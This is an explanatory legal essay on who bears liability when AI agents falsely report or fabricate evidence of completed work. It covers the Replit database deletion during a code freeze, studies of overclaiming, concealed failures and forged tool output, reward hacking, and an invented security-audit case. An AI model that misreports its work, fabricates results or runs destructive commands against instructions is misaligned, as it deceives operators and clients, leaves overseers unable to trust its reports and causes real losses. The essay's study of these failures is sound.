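# Legal responsibility when AI agents fabricate evidence of completed work

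## The parties, the false report and the basic law

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to edit files, run programs, query databases and send email. Businesses now give agents work that they used to give to employees or contractors, and at the end the agent reports what it did. Sometimes the report is false. It may describe a review that the agent never finished, or include results from tests that it never ran. When someone relies on the report and loses money, the legal question is whether the loss falls on the company that developed the agent, the business that set it to work, or the person who trusted the result. Courts have long-standing rules for careless work, defective products and false statements, and an agent's false report can involve all three.

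An agent's run produces two records. The transcript is a step-by-step log of the agent's messages, its tool calls (each command it issued, each file it opened) and their results. The completion report is the agent's final account, usually a short message and sometimes also a saved document. The software around the model logs tool calls as they happen, but the model writes the report in prose afterwards, and usually nothing checks the report against the transcript.

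Most people read only the agent's written report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes programmers who hand off a task, go away and come back to a report, which is often all they read before accepting the work. Other agents that pick up the job later also depend on the report. In a mid-2026 Platformer interview, *Replit's CEO on building a company that can run itself*, Amjad Masad, who runs the agent seller Replit, said that most engineers no longer look at the code. Replit's own engineers look when it is about to go live, and the company is automating more and more of that review. This may be partly laziness, but a transcript can run to hundreds of steps, and an operator who reads all of them loses much of the time that the agent was meant to save.

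The harm this habit does depends on whether anything else would reveal that the work failed. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues examined, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added start-up code and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server, got the same errors and objected. The agent only then discovered that its code had been discarding every database command it was supposed to run. The restart exposed the false report within minutes. A security review has no such quick test, because a flaw that nobody looked for stays hidden until somebody exploits it.

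### Honest failure, error, overclaim and fabrication

An agent can fail to finish a task without misreporting anything. If it opens only half the files and reports this, the failure is honest. The operator knows how much the agent did and can finish the job or refuse to pay.

A factual error about the world, commonly called a hallucination, is a false statement about something other than the agent's own work, such as a reference to a nonexistent software function or an incorrect legal deadline. A reader can check the statement against outside sources.

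An overclaim is a completion report that asserts work which the agent's own record shows it did not do. This definition follows *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), whose standard example is a claim to have read a file that the agent never opened. An overclaim can be identified from the transcript alone. The test requires no finding about intent, so it avoids the question of whether a language model can lie. It also doesn't depend on the quality of the finished work. If an agent reports reading files it never opened, the report is an overclaim even if the files turn out to contain no errors.

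Smyth and colleagues use "omission" for a report that neither claims full coverage nor admits the gap. They count omissions separately from overclaims but group both as misleading. The distinction is worth keeping for legal purposes because the law has generally been slower to penalise silence than a false assertion.

Fabricated evidence goes beyond a bare overclaim by adding invented test results, files, data or records that make undone work look done. With an overclaim, the reader has only the agent's word, and a sceptical reader will want to see the test output. Fabricated output satisfies that request, so it defeats the modest check one would expect of a careful operator. The distinction therefore matters most when a court asks whether the operator should have noticed that the work was not done.

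Real reports do not always fit these definitions neatly. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in more than a third of the work reports they sampled, and they stress that such claims often appear alongside genuine work. In one of their cases, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong place and the requested delivery had not happened. In another, the agent rebuilt a plug-in and tested it against a stand-in for the real program. The test passed and the agent reported that the plug-in would start without hanging, but it hung at the user's next attempt. The agent had run the test but drawn a false conclusion from it. That looks more like poor professional judgment than forgery, and there is no reason to expect the law to treat the two alike.

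### Developer, operator, client

The developer is the company that trains the model or the company that builds and sells the agent, and these are often different companies. Replit sells an agent that, according to The Stack, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in July 2025. A claimant may therefore have to work out whether a false report came from how Anthropic trained the model or from the tools, instructions and documents Replit gave it.

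The operator is the business or professional that sets the agent to work and relies on the result or passes it on. The client is the person or firm the operator does the work for. The operator has one contract with the developer, normally on the developer's standard terms, and another with the client. The client and the developer usually have no contract with each other.

If no contract links the parties, a claim for compensation normally falls under tort, the law of civil wrongs, which in the United States is mostly state law. The most common tort is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Because negligence concerns conduct, the developer can be liable for how it trained and tested the agent, and the operator for accepting a report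 it should have checked.

Product liability law covers harm from defective products. Under US law, a product can be defective because of a flaw in how a particular item was made, a flaw in the design that every item shares, or inadequate instructions or warnings. Commercial makers and sellers are liable for harm from these defects, even to people who never bought anything from them. Whether an AI agent is a product in this sense is disputed.

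Strict liability means liability without proof of carelessness. It is the usual rule for manufacturing flaws. If a bottle explodes because of a crack in the glass, the bottler is liable however good its inspections were. The claimant must still prove the defect and show that it caused the harm. Strict liability for designs and warnings is less strict than it sounds, because many US courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have done better, which is close to asking whether it was negligent.

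Contract law enforces promises. If a firm promises to review a stated set of files and reviews only some of them, it has broken the contract, and good faith is generally no defence. Many professionals promise only to use reasonable care, which is a weaker obligation. The parties can also limit in advance what either will owe, and software companies almost always do. With few exceptions, only the parties can enforce a contract, so a client who wants to sue the developer must usually rely on tort, where the rules on purely financial loss restrict such claims.

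### The Replit incident of July 2025

When people talk about agents faking their work, they most often have in mind the case of Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in business software. Lemkin set out to build a commercial app without a professional programmer, by telling Replit's agent in ordinary language what the app should do.

He began posting about the project on 11 July 2025. Gil's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* reports that by the fourth day the agent had generated fake reports, filled the system with invented people and overwritten real data with fake entries. It had also built a parallel, fake algorithm that made the app appear to work. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes a post of 17 July in which Lemkin accused the agent of covering up bugs with "fake data,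 fake reports" and of lying about a unit test, an automated check on one piece of the code. Headlines collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* put the number of invented users at 4,000.

Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the wording from his screenshots as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". His company's account, SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, mentions eleven separate warnings in capital letters. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the live production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Some database queries had apparently come back empty, and the agent had then run destructive commands without permission. It could delete live data because Replit's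 platform then used a single database for development and production. SaaStr wrote that it had never imagined such an arrangement.

When asked about the deletion, the agent confessed and said it had "panicked". The confession, which newspapers emphasized, is weak evidence because an agent's explanation of its own conduct is another report composed after the fact, and deserves no more trust than its other reports. In the same exchanges, the agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, would not work. That falsehood could have done lasting damage, but Fortune reported that he then recovered the data himself. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, already described rollback as covering database changes.

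According to the dates in Lemkin's posts, the fake data and false test claims came before the deletion, so they cannot have been an attempt to cover it up, as retellings tend to suggest. The events would also raise separate legal questions. The invented users and test results are fabricated evidence. The deletion is a harmful act against instructions, and it would have been just as harmful if the agent had reported it accurately. The statement about recovery is mostly a factual error about what Replit's platform could do, rather than about what the agent had done.

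In a public post on 20 July, which NDTV reproduced in part, Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this "unacceptable". He said that Replit had backups and had begun to separate development from production databases, and he promised a refund, a postmortem and a planning mode in which the agent could discuss the work without changing it. He also said that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation. Replit (2025) announced this access in a release note of 1 August, along with a display that made development and production databases easier to tell apart. Lemkin welcomed the changes, but SaaStr doubted that they would make a freeze enforceable.

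Replit confirmed the deletion, the existence of backups and the gap in the agent's documentation. The evidence for the invented users, the false test results, the number and wording of the warnings and the order of events is Lemkin's account and the screenshots he chose to post. The Stack pointed out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence. The count of lost records in the screenshots comes from the agent's own output. These limits don't make his account unlikely, and Replit's response is consistent with it, but a court would want the transcript.

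People immediately disagreed about who was to blame. The Stack suggested that Lemkin had failed to read the manual and had trusted a probabilistic model's output, while Masad held that the deletion should never have been possible, whatever the user did. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement about the database instead of relying on it.

### The audit example

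Lemkin was both the operator and the injured party. He got his data back, and Replit offered him a refund. The harder legal questions arise when the injured party is a client who never dealt with the developer and the loss can't be undone, so the following sections test the doctrines on an invented case, the audit example.

A consultancy sells a client a security review of its software for $20,000 and gives the job to an AI agent. The agent opens 27 of the software's 40 files. It states in its completion report that it reviewed all 40, and it attaches results of security tests it never ran. The consultancy reads the report but not the transcript, finds nothing wrong and delivers the review. An intruder then uses a flaw in one of the 13 unopened files to break in and destroy the client's customer database. The client spends $100,000 restoring the database and loses another $500,000 in business.

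The statement about the 40 files is an overclaim, and the test results are fabricated evidence. If the report had given the true figure of 27, this would have been an honest failure, and the consultancy could have sent the agent back to finish or opened the remaining files itself. If the agent had opened the flawed file and wrongly judged it safe, the report would have been wrong about the software but accurate about the work done. The transcript makes these cases easy to tell apart, because it shows that the agent opened 27 files and ran no tests.

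The client's most obvious claim is against the consultancy, which promised a review and did not deliver one. But the loss is $600,000, thirty times the fee. The consultancy's contract may cap its liability, or the consultancy may not have enough money to pay. The intruder is unlikely to be found. The remaining possible defendant is the developer, whose agent produced the false report but who has no contract with the client.

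## How often agents misreport their work, and why

In the audit example, the developer would probably argue that it could not have expected an agent to report 13 unopened files as reviewed. Both negligence law and the test that most US courts apply to defective designs hold a company liable only for risks it could reasonably have foreseen. It is enough that false completion reports were a known kind of failure and that someone would predictably rely on one, even if the developer could not have foreseen this particular client or intruder. How often agents misreport their work is therefore part of the legal case, and several research groups have measured it.

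In some studies, researchers gave agents ordinary work that the agents could finish, or examined records of real use. These figures help indicate what a business should expect on a normal day. In other studies, researchers broke a tool, removed a file or put the agent under pressure. Those tests show how agents report when work goes wrong, but the percentages depend on how difficult the researchers made the conditions and are not rates for everyday use.

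### Ordinary tasks that the agent could finish

OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues built to compare agents' reports with their transcripts, is the closest test to the audit example. One of its five tasks is a security audit of a billing service. The others are a review of cloud infrastructure settings, a decision on whether payments software is ready for release, a check of a collection of mathematical proofs, and a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog. Each task requires the agent to review between 100 and 519 files.

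Nothing obstructed the agents' work. The researchers did not break any tools or pressure the agents, and every set of files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The files for the security audit filled only 3.5% of the smallest window. The prompts asked the agent to explain how it had chosen what to review, so an agent that had skipped files had an obvious place to say so.

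Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line products. Four open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs. Software searched each transcript for lines of text that appear in only one file. A file counted as touched if at least one of those lines had reached the agent.

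Even by this standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A language model compared the reports from those runs with the list of touched files. It classified 409 as falsely claiming a complete review and another 213 as failing to disclose the untouched files, so 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The other 152 reports disclosed that the review was incomplete.

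| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim of full review | Gap undisclosed | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 85% |
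| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 96% |

The models' reports differ in how they mislead as well as how often. Every misleading report from Claude Opus 5 contained a false statement, while most of Grok-4.6's only failed to mention the gap in the work. A client suing over a false statement would have an easier case against the developer of Opus 5 than against the developer of Grok-4.6, although an omission can leave the client just as badly informed.

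Smyth and colleagues had also planted between one and four defects in each set of files, such as code that stored and returned full payment-card numbers. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file, a ratio of about 1.8. The main reason is that agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence had reached them but only 1.8% of the rest. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was unfinished. These figures pool tasks of unequal difficulty, so the ratio is rough, but it still supports the link a client would need to establish between a false claim of full review and an undetected flaw.

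A developer's expert witness could point out that the researchers used only five tasks and refined them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The researchers also made the tasks demanding because simpler file sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore describe long reviews of many connected files, which limits how widely they apply, although a security review fits that description.

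The lenient file test favours the developers. It credits an agent with a whole file after one line, and in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. A stricter test would find more incomplete reviews. The judge is easier to challenge, because Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, classified the reports, including those of three other Anthropic models, and it saw the coverage figures but not the transcripts. But software had already determined which files the agent touched, so the judge only had to decide what the report claimed about them. That leaves less room for error than judging the quality of a review.

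In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required or forbade six of the models to delegate parts of the work to subagents, helper agents that the main agent directs. Requiring subagents led the agents to read more of the files and cut false claims of full review from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. More capable models within a family were no better at disclosing gaps. It appears that developers can reduce false reports by making agents more thorough, without making them more likely to disclose what they skipped.

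Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers agents working in AppWorld, an existing test that uses simulated personal apps and checks the state of their databases after each task. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of the failed tasks ended with a claim of success. This suggests that when a task fails, the agent's report will often conceal it, though the figure doesn't show how many of a business's tasks will fail.

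### Records of real use

Yang and colleagues found false claims in more than a third of 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of programmers' real conversations with coding agents during ordinary programming. One author annotated the reports by hand and another checked the labels. They counted a claim as false only if it conflicted with the records or asserted more than the records established, so a missing test was not enough by itself.

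In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged the agent and the agent had backed down, 69.3% of the disputed claims overstated the success of the task. Resolving each case took an average of 4.3 more user messages. That effort is trivial compared with the client's $600,000 loss in the audit example, but these figures cover only cases in which someone noticed the problem.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a programmer objected to something the agent had done. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate reporting by the agent, a share that grew over time even as the episodes became less frequent. The method misses any false report that the programmer believed, as happened in the audit example. The two studies also overlap, because Tang and colleagues drew part of their data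 from SWE-chat, where Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses they analysed. Together, the studies are good evidence about programmers using Claude but weaker evidence about the industry.

Users' complaints describe similar behavior. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents mishandling delegated work and found 6,623 instances. In 679 of these, or 10.3%, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after saying it had changed it. People post about what annoys them, so the 10.3% figure does not measure how often agents misreport their work. In the paper's survey of 73 experienced users, the failures respondents had encountered most often differed from those most common in the Reddit posts.

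The survey is more useful on whether users can spot the problem. Across 23 types of failure, the frequent agent users who responded tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). They rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice. However, only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and their ratings were opinions.

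In the audit example the agent also invented test results, but there is less field evidence on outright invention. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a test in which agents wrote research papers and a model judge passed only 21 of 135 for integrity. When 256 numbers from 18 of the papers were traced by hand, about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. On a sample of 30 papers, a second judging set-up passed twice as many as the first, so the failure rate depends heavily on the judge. If invention is the rarer fault, a developer might admit that it foresaw overclaims but deny that it foresaw forged test results, though the tests that provoke misreporting make that position hard to defend.

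### Tests that provoke false reports

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks in which something essential was missing or broken. When agents could not open the file they needed, they hid the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. In another version, where a similarly named file would open instead, in 53.6% of cases agents answered from that wrong file without disclosing the switch.

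The most serious result came from tasks that asked the agent to download a document that did not exist and then analyse it. In 45% of cases, on average, the agent wrote the document itself, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. Some of the invented documents were medical records. The researchers counted an agent as honest if either its answer or the file hinted that the contents were synthetic. GPT-5 labelled its invented files, so its rate of passing them off as real was zero.

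Three of the models hid fewer failures when the researchers stopped requiring answers in a fixed format, a common requirement in business software. Explicitly telling those models not to guess and to report problems cut their concealment rates from 64–83% to 25–50%. An operator can therefore reduce the risk with a careful prompt but cannot remove it. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

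*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on everyday tasks in simulated apps, with added pressure. The pressure might be an order from an apparent superior, a threat to the agent's future use, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. An honest response was always available. The share of classified runs judged deceptive ranged from 0 of 472 for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 15%, and its GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 1.7%.

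Individual cases are more informative than the averages. One agent, asked to process Amazon returns, ran into login and programming errors and processed none of the returns. It then generated what looked like tool output, with specific return identifiers, and reported success. This closely resembles the forged security tests in the audit example.

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of pressure using 1,532 tasks, each written in two versions. One was neutral, and the other added a threat, a reward, weak oversight or a conflict between goals without changing the facts or tools. Averaged over nine models, the deception rate rose under pressure from about 10% to 51% in tasks using tools, from about 10% to 37% in coding, and from 31% to 87% in long tasks with changing information. A prospective reward usually had more effect than a threat, at least in the tool tasks, and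 the most effective inducements resembled ordinary business incentives. When Claude Opus 5 was given four inducements at once, its deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3% and its outright refusals rose to 57%, apparently because the manipulation had become obvious.

The neutral rates matter too, although some neutral tasks included a tool that failed. A language model again did the judging, but Xu and colleagues checked its judgments against volunteers' on 100 cases and found 97% agreement.

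Results for the same model vary widely between tests. Claude Opus 5 had a clean record in AgentDecept, yet it misled in 58% of DecepEval's neutral long tasks and after 59% of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in only 1.5% of the neutral long tasks but misled after 95% of its incomplete reviews. Neither a developer nor a claimant can therefore prove how reliably an agent reports its work with a single score. The result from file reviews is the most relevant to the audit example.

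These researchers use the word "deception", but none of their results depends on showing that a model meant to deceive. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assess what the agent reported and set aside its intent. Guo and colleagues compare the success a report conveys with the success the transcript shows. Xu and colleagues define deception as goal-directed, but in practice their judge looks for conflicts between the agent's output and the facts it had received.

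That helps a claimant, because negligence concerns the company's conduct and product liability concerns the condition of the product. A smoke alarm that signals "all clear" during a fire is defective, whatever the internal cause. Arguing that software cannot lie therefore does not help the developer against either claim. Fraud, by contrast, generally requires that the defendant knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

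### Why agents misreport

The leading explanation is that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, a grader (a person, another model or a program) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader that sees only the final report cannot distinguish a finished task from a convincing false claim to have finished it. An admission of partial work may then score lower than a false claim of completion, in which case training will make the agent less honest.

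A grader that checks the result can also miss false reports. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to deliver audio clips through an authorised route and report accurately on the delivery. In two recorded attempts, the agent tried an unauthorised route and the tool rejected it. The agent acknowledged the failure in one attempt but falsely reported in the other that it had delivered the clips. Both attempts earned full reward because the program checked only the final state, not the record of what had happened. Equal scores give the agent no reason to tell the truth, though they don't encourage it to lie. Zhang and colleagues found a worse case, in which an agent that could not forward a return label wrote its own, emailed it under the original filename and reported success. It received a higher task score than an agent that admitted the problem.

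Advani found that model graders also treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work is complete, and agents that fail without reporting it write this kind of message.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, offers some support for this explanation. Its experiments tested models on tasks where completing the task conflicted with honesty. Smyth and colleagues cite the study as a sign that reinforcement learning can make models respond increasingly to what they predict a grader will reward, and that this can lead them to put finishing the task ahead of honesty.

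Smyth and colleagues offer a second explanation, in which no grader rewarded a false report. If the training tasks were easy, the agent always did the work it reported, so an agent that had learned to claim completion would have behaved like one that had learned to complete the work. The difference would appear only after release, when a customer set a task long enough that the work became hard while claiming completion stayed easy. Guo and colleagues add that a tool failure often reaches the agent as a short line of text with no instruction about what to do next, so the agent carries on as if the step had worked.

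The evidence is mixed on whether agents misreport their work more often on long or difficult tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found cheating concentrated in its hardest tasks, and the highest rates in DecepEval came from long tasks. But Advani found more false claims of success on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Length probably makes unfinished work more common, but it does not explain why agents fail to mention that the work is unfinished.

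None of this proves why a given agent filed a given report, and Smyth and colleagues did not test their explanations. But the causes they propose all lie in how the developer trained, graded or built the agent, which matters for liability because an operator can neither see nor change these things. Letting the grader inspect the transcript may not be enough to prevent misreporting. METR investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. It found faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, which the agents had expected the scorer to read.

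### What developers have published

Developers describe known faults in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, dated August 2025, is the most important admission because it identifies a cause. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced false claims by o3, an earlier model, about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The remedy OpenAI described was to train on impossible tasks and reward the model for admitting failure. Earlier, in April 2025, the outside research group Transluce had published an investigation of false claims by a pre-release version of o3.

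Smyth and colleagues also quote the 2026 cards. Anthropic's cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 include scores for "false completion claims", so the company was measuring the behaviour. In its card for Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, released the same month, lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. The three GPT-5.6 models came after OpenAI's remedy for o3, but they still misled after 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench.

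If the audit example took place in late 2026, these documents would make it hard for either company to defend itself by claiming surprise. That defence would be more arguable in an earlier case. When Lemkin's agent produced false test results in July 2025, Transluce's findings were public but OpenAI's explanation was not. Both also concerned an OpenAI model, whereas Replit's agent ran on an Anthropic model. That difference may not help the defence much, since US product law generally expects a maker to keep up with what experts in its field know. The same expectation would apply to a company that builds an agent on someone else's model and can read the model's card before selling the agent.

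An admission that a behaviour exists does not establish how often it occurs in a particular product, or that a safer design was available. It also does not settle whether a line in a system card adequately warns a consultancy that may never have read the card.

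## Whether an agent is a product, and which losses count

In the audit example, the evidence on false reports helps the client's product claim only if product liability law applies. The client must show that the agent is a product, since that law does not cover services, and that its own loss is of a kind the law compensates. Lawyers have argued more about whether AI is a product, but for a business client the kind of loss probably matters more, because it also limits negligence claims.

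### Software as a product or a service

US courts often start from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a nonbinding summary of case law that many of them follow. It defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption" and includes other things, such as electricity, when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property. Services are not products, even when a business sells them, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. An agent that runs on the developer's servers is hard to classify under these rules. The customer pays for access and receives nothing tangible, but the developer sells the same thing to thousands of customers, as a manufacturer does.

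For decades courts mostly avoided deciding whether software is a product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, explain that courts generally handled software disputes under the contract users accept before starting the program. According to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), defective software had by then never led to a product liability verdict. Berbari and Laws cite a federal court in Kentucky that rejected a claim over video games because ideas and expressive content are not products, and one in New York that classified an online retailer's website as a service.

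*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an older case about a book, is closer to the problem of false reports. Two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier rulings had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. The court suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

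### The reasoning in *Garcia*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. A 14-year-old boy had become intensely attached to chatbots on Character A.I., an app in which users talk to invented characters. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the ground that the app was a service rather than a product. When considering such a request, a court takes the claimant's allegations as true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

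Florida's version of strict liability does not define "product", so the court looked at how other courts had treated apps and websites. They generally agreed that ideas, images and words are not products, but that the thing carrying them can be. A Florida trial court had applied this distinction in 2022, when a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the Lyft app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than any idea it expressed.

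The mother's complaint concerned both what the characters had written, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and how the company had built the app. It alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. It held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

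That reasoning can be challenged because every sentence a language model writes depends on some design choice. If courts applied the reasoning broadly, almost nothing would be left of the exception for ideas. The developer in the audit example would make this argument, because the client's loss came from the consultancy's trust in a written statement that the agent had reviewed 40 files, and a written statement looks like expression.

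The client can reasonably answer that its complaint is about how the developer built the agent, which writes its report with nothing to check the report against the transcript. The false statement also concerns the agent's own operation. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty communicates something too, but nobody would call the reading an idea. The invented test results strengthen the comparison, since the consultancy used them as it would use instrument readings. The report is therefore closer to the chart than to the mushroom book, though no court in these cases had to decide the point.

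### How later courts have treated the question

*Garcia* does not bind other courts, and no appeal court reviewed it. The judge refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties later settled. Lawyers disagree about what it decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open when the case went forward, while McWaters and Stubblefield write that the court agreed with the mother that the app was a product. The order's wording supports McWaters and Stubblefield, but the court was ruling on unproven allegations.

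Newer suits are numerous but have done little to settle whether a chatbot is a product. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI that the National Law Review describes as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology. The court named the group "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but the name does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In April a federal judge let another suit with a strict liability claim continue, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the dispute was about whether to wait for a parallel state case. Google has contested product status directly, arguing in a May 2026 motion that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable target for product claims, as reported in Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*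 (2026).

Courts hearing social media cases have split on whether the platforms are products. In 2023 a federal court in California held that some platform functions were similar enough to tangible property to support product claims. The same year, a California state court held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims proceed. In March 2026 a California jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent. Although the finding was negligence, the law firm Epstein Becker Green calls the verdict an application of "product liability logic".

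New York's courts have been less receptive. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), decided by the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, people bereaved by a racist mass shooting in Buffalo sued the platforms on which the gunman had seen racist material. Much like the mother in *Garcia*, they argued that they were suing product designers, not publishers. *Social Media Services Aren’t Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that the majority did not accept that the case was only about design. It dismissed the claims under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The New York Attorney General (2026) has since argued in a brief that social media platforms can face product claims under New York law. Section 230 should matter less for an agent because the developer's own model produces the agent's report,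 although a developer might still try to invoke it.

A claimant must also be specific. In *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025), according to Dechert, a federal magistrate judge dismissed product claims because the parents who sued had not clearly identified the product or the design defect. A claim that alleges only that "the agent lied" would risk dismissal for the same reason. The claimant would do better to identify the product as the component that writes the completion report, and the defect as its failure to check that report against the transcript.

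### Agents sold to businesses

Character A.I. was an app for the general public, and according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, the court in *Garcia* treated the chatbot as a consumer product. But the Restatement's definition of a product is not limited to consumer products, and makers of factory machinery regularly face product claims. The client's claim should therefore not fail just because the agent was used for business.

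Whether an agent counts as a product may depend on how the developer supplies it. *Garcia* relied partly on a case about the dating app Grindr, where it mattered that the company had designed the app, marketed it worldwide and earned revenue from it. An off-the-shelf coding agent fits that description. An agent that the developer's engineers configure for one consultancy, with its own instructions and connections to the consultancy's systems, looks more like a commissioned service. A court also has reason to judge an agent by professional standards because it does work that people used to buy as a professional service. The insurer Nippon Life took that approach when it sued OpenAI in March 2026. Epstein Becker Green describes the complaint as framing OpenAI as a service provider with professional liability rather than as the maker of a defective product.

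Judges are also more willing to hold businesses to their contracts. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites earlier scholarship on how unusual it is that software vendors can disclaim all liability. Such a disclaimer would bind the consultancy but normally not the client, which never accepted the developer's terms.

A client who loses on the product question could still claim negligence, which does not require a product. In *Garcia*, the court separately allowed a negligence claim because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. Bills in Congress would declare AI a product, which would help claimants who want to avoid proving carelessness, but the bills would not by themselves make a financial loss count as property damage.

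### The economic loss rule

In most US states a person cannot recover purely financial loss through a tort claim for negligence or a defective product. The leading decision on products is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), in which companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' faulty turbines for repair costs and lost income. The turbines had damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court ruled for the maker, holding that a business whose purchase fails to work should seek a remedy under its contract. The court warned that contract law would otherwise "drown in a sea of tort". The case arose under maritime law, but most states apply a similar rule.

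One reason for the rule is that businesses can agree in advance who bears these risks. A buyer can pay more for a stronger warranty, or pay less and insure itself, and a later tort claim would undo that bargain. Another reason is that financial loss spreads much further than physical damage. A false security review might reach the client's lenders, insurers and customers, and each could lose money by trusting it. The developer could then face claims far out of proportion to its fault or the price it charged.

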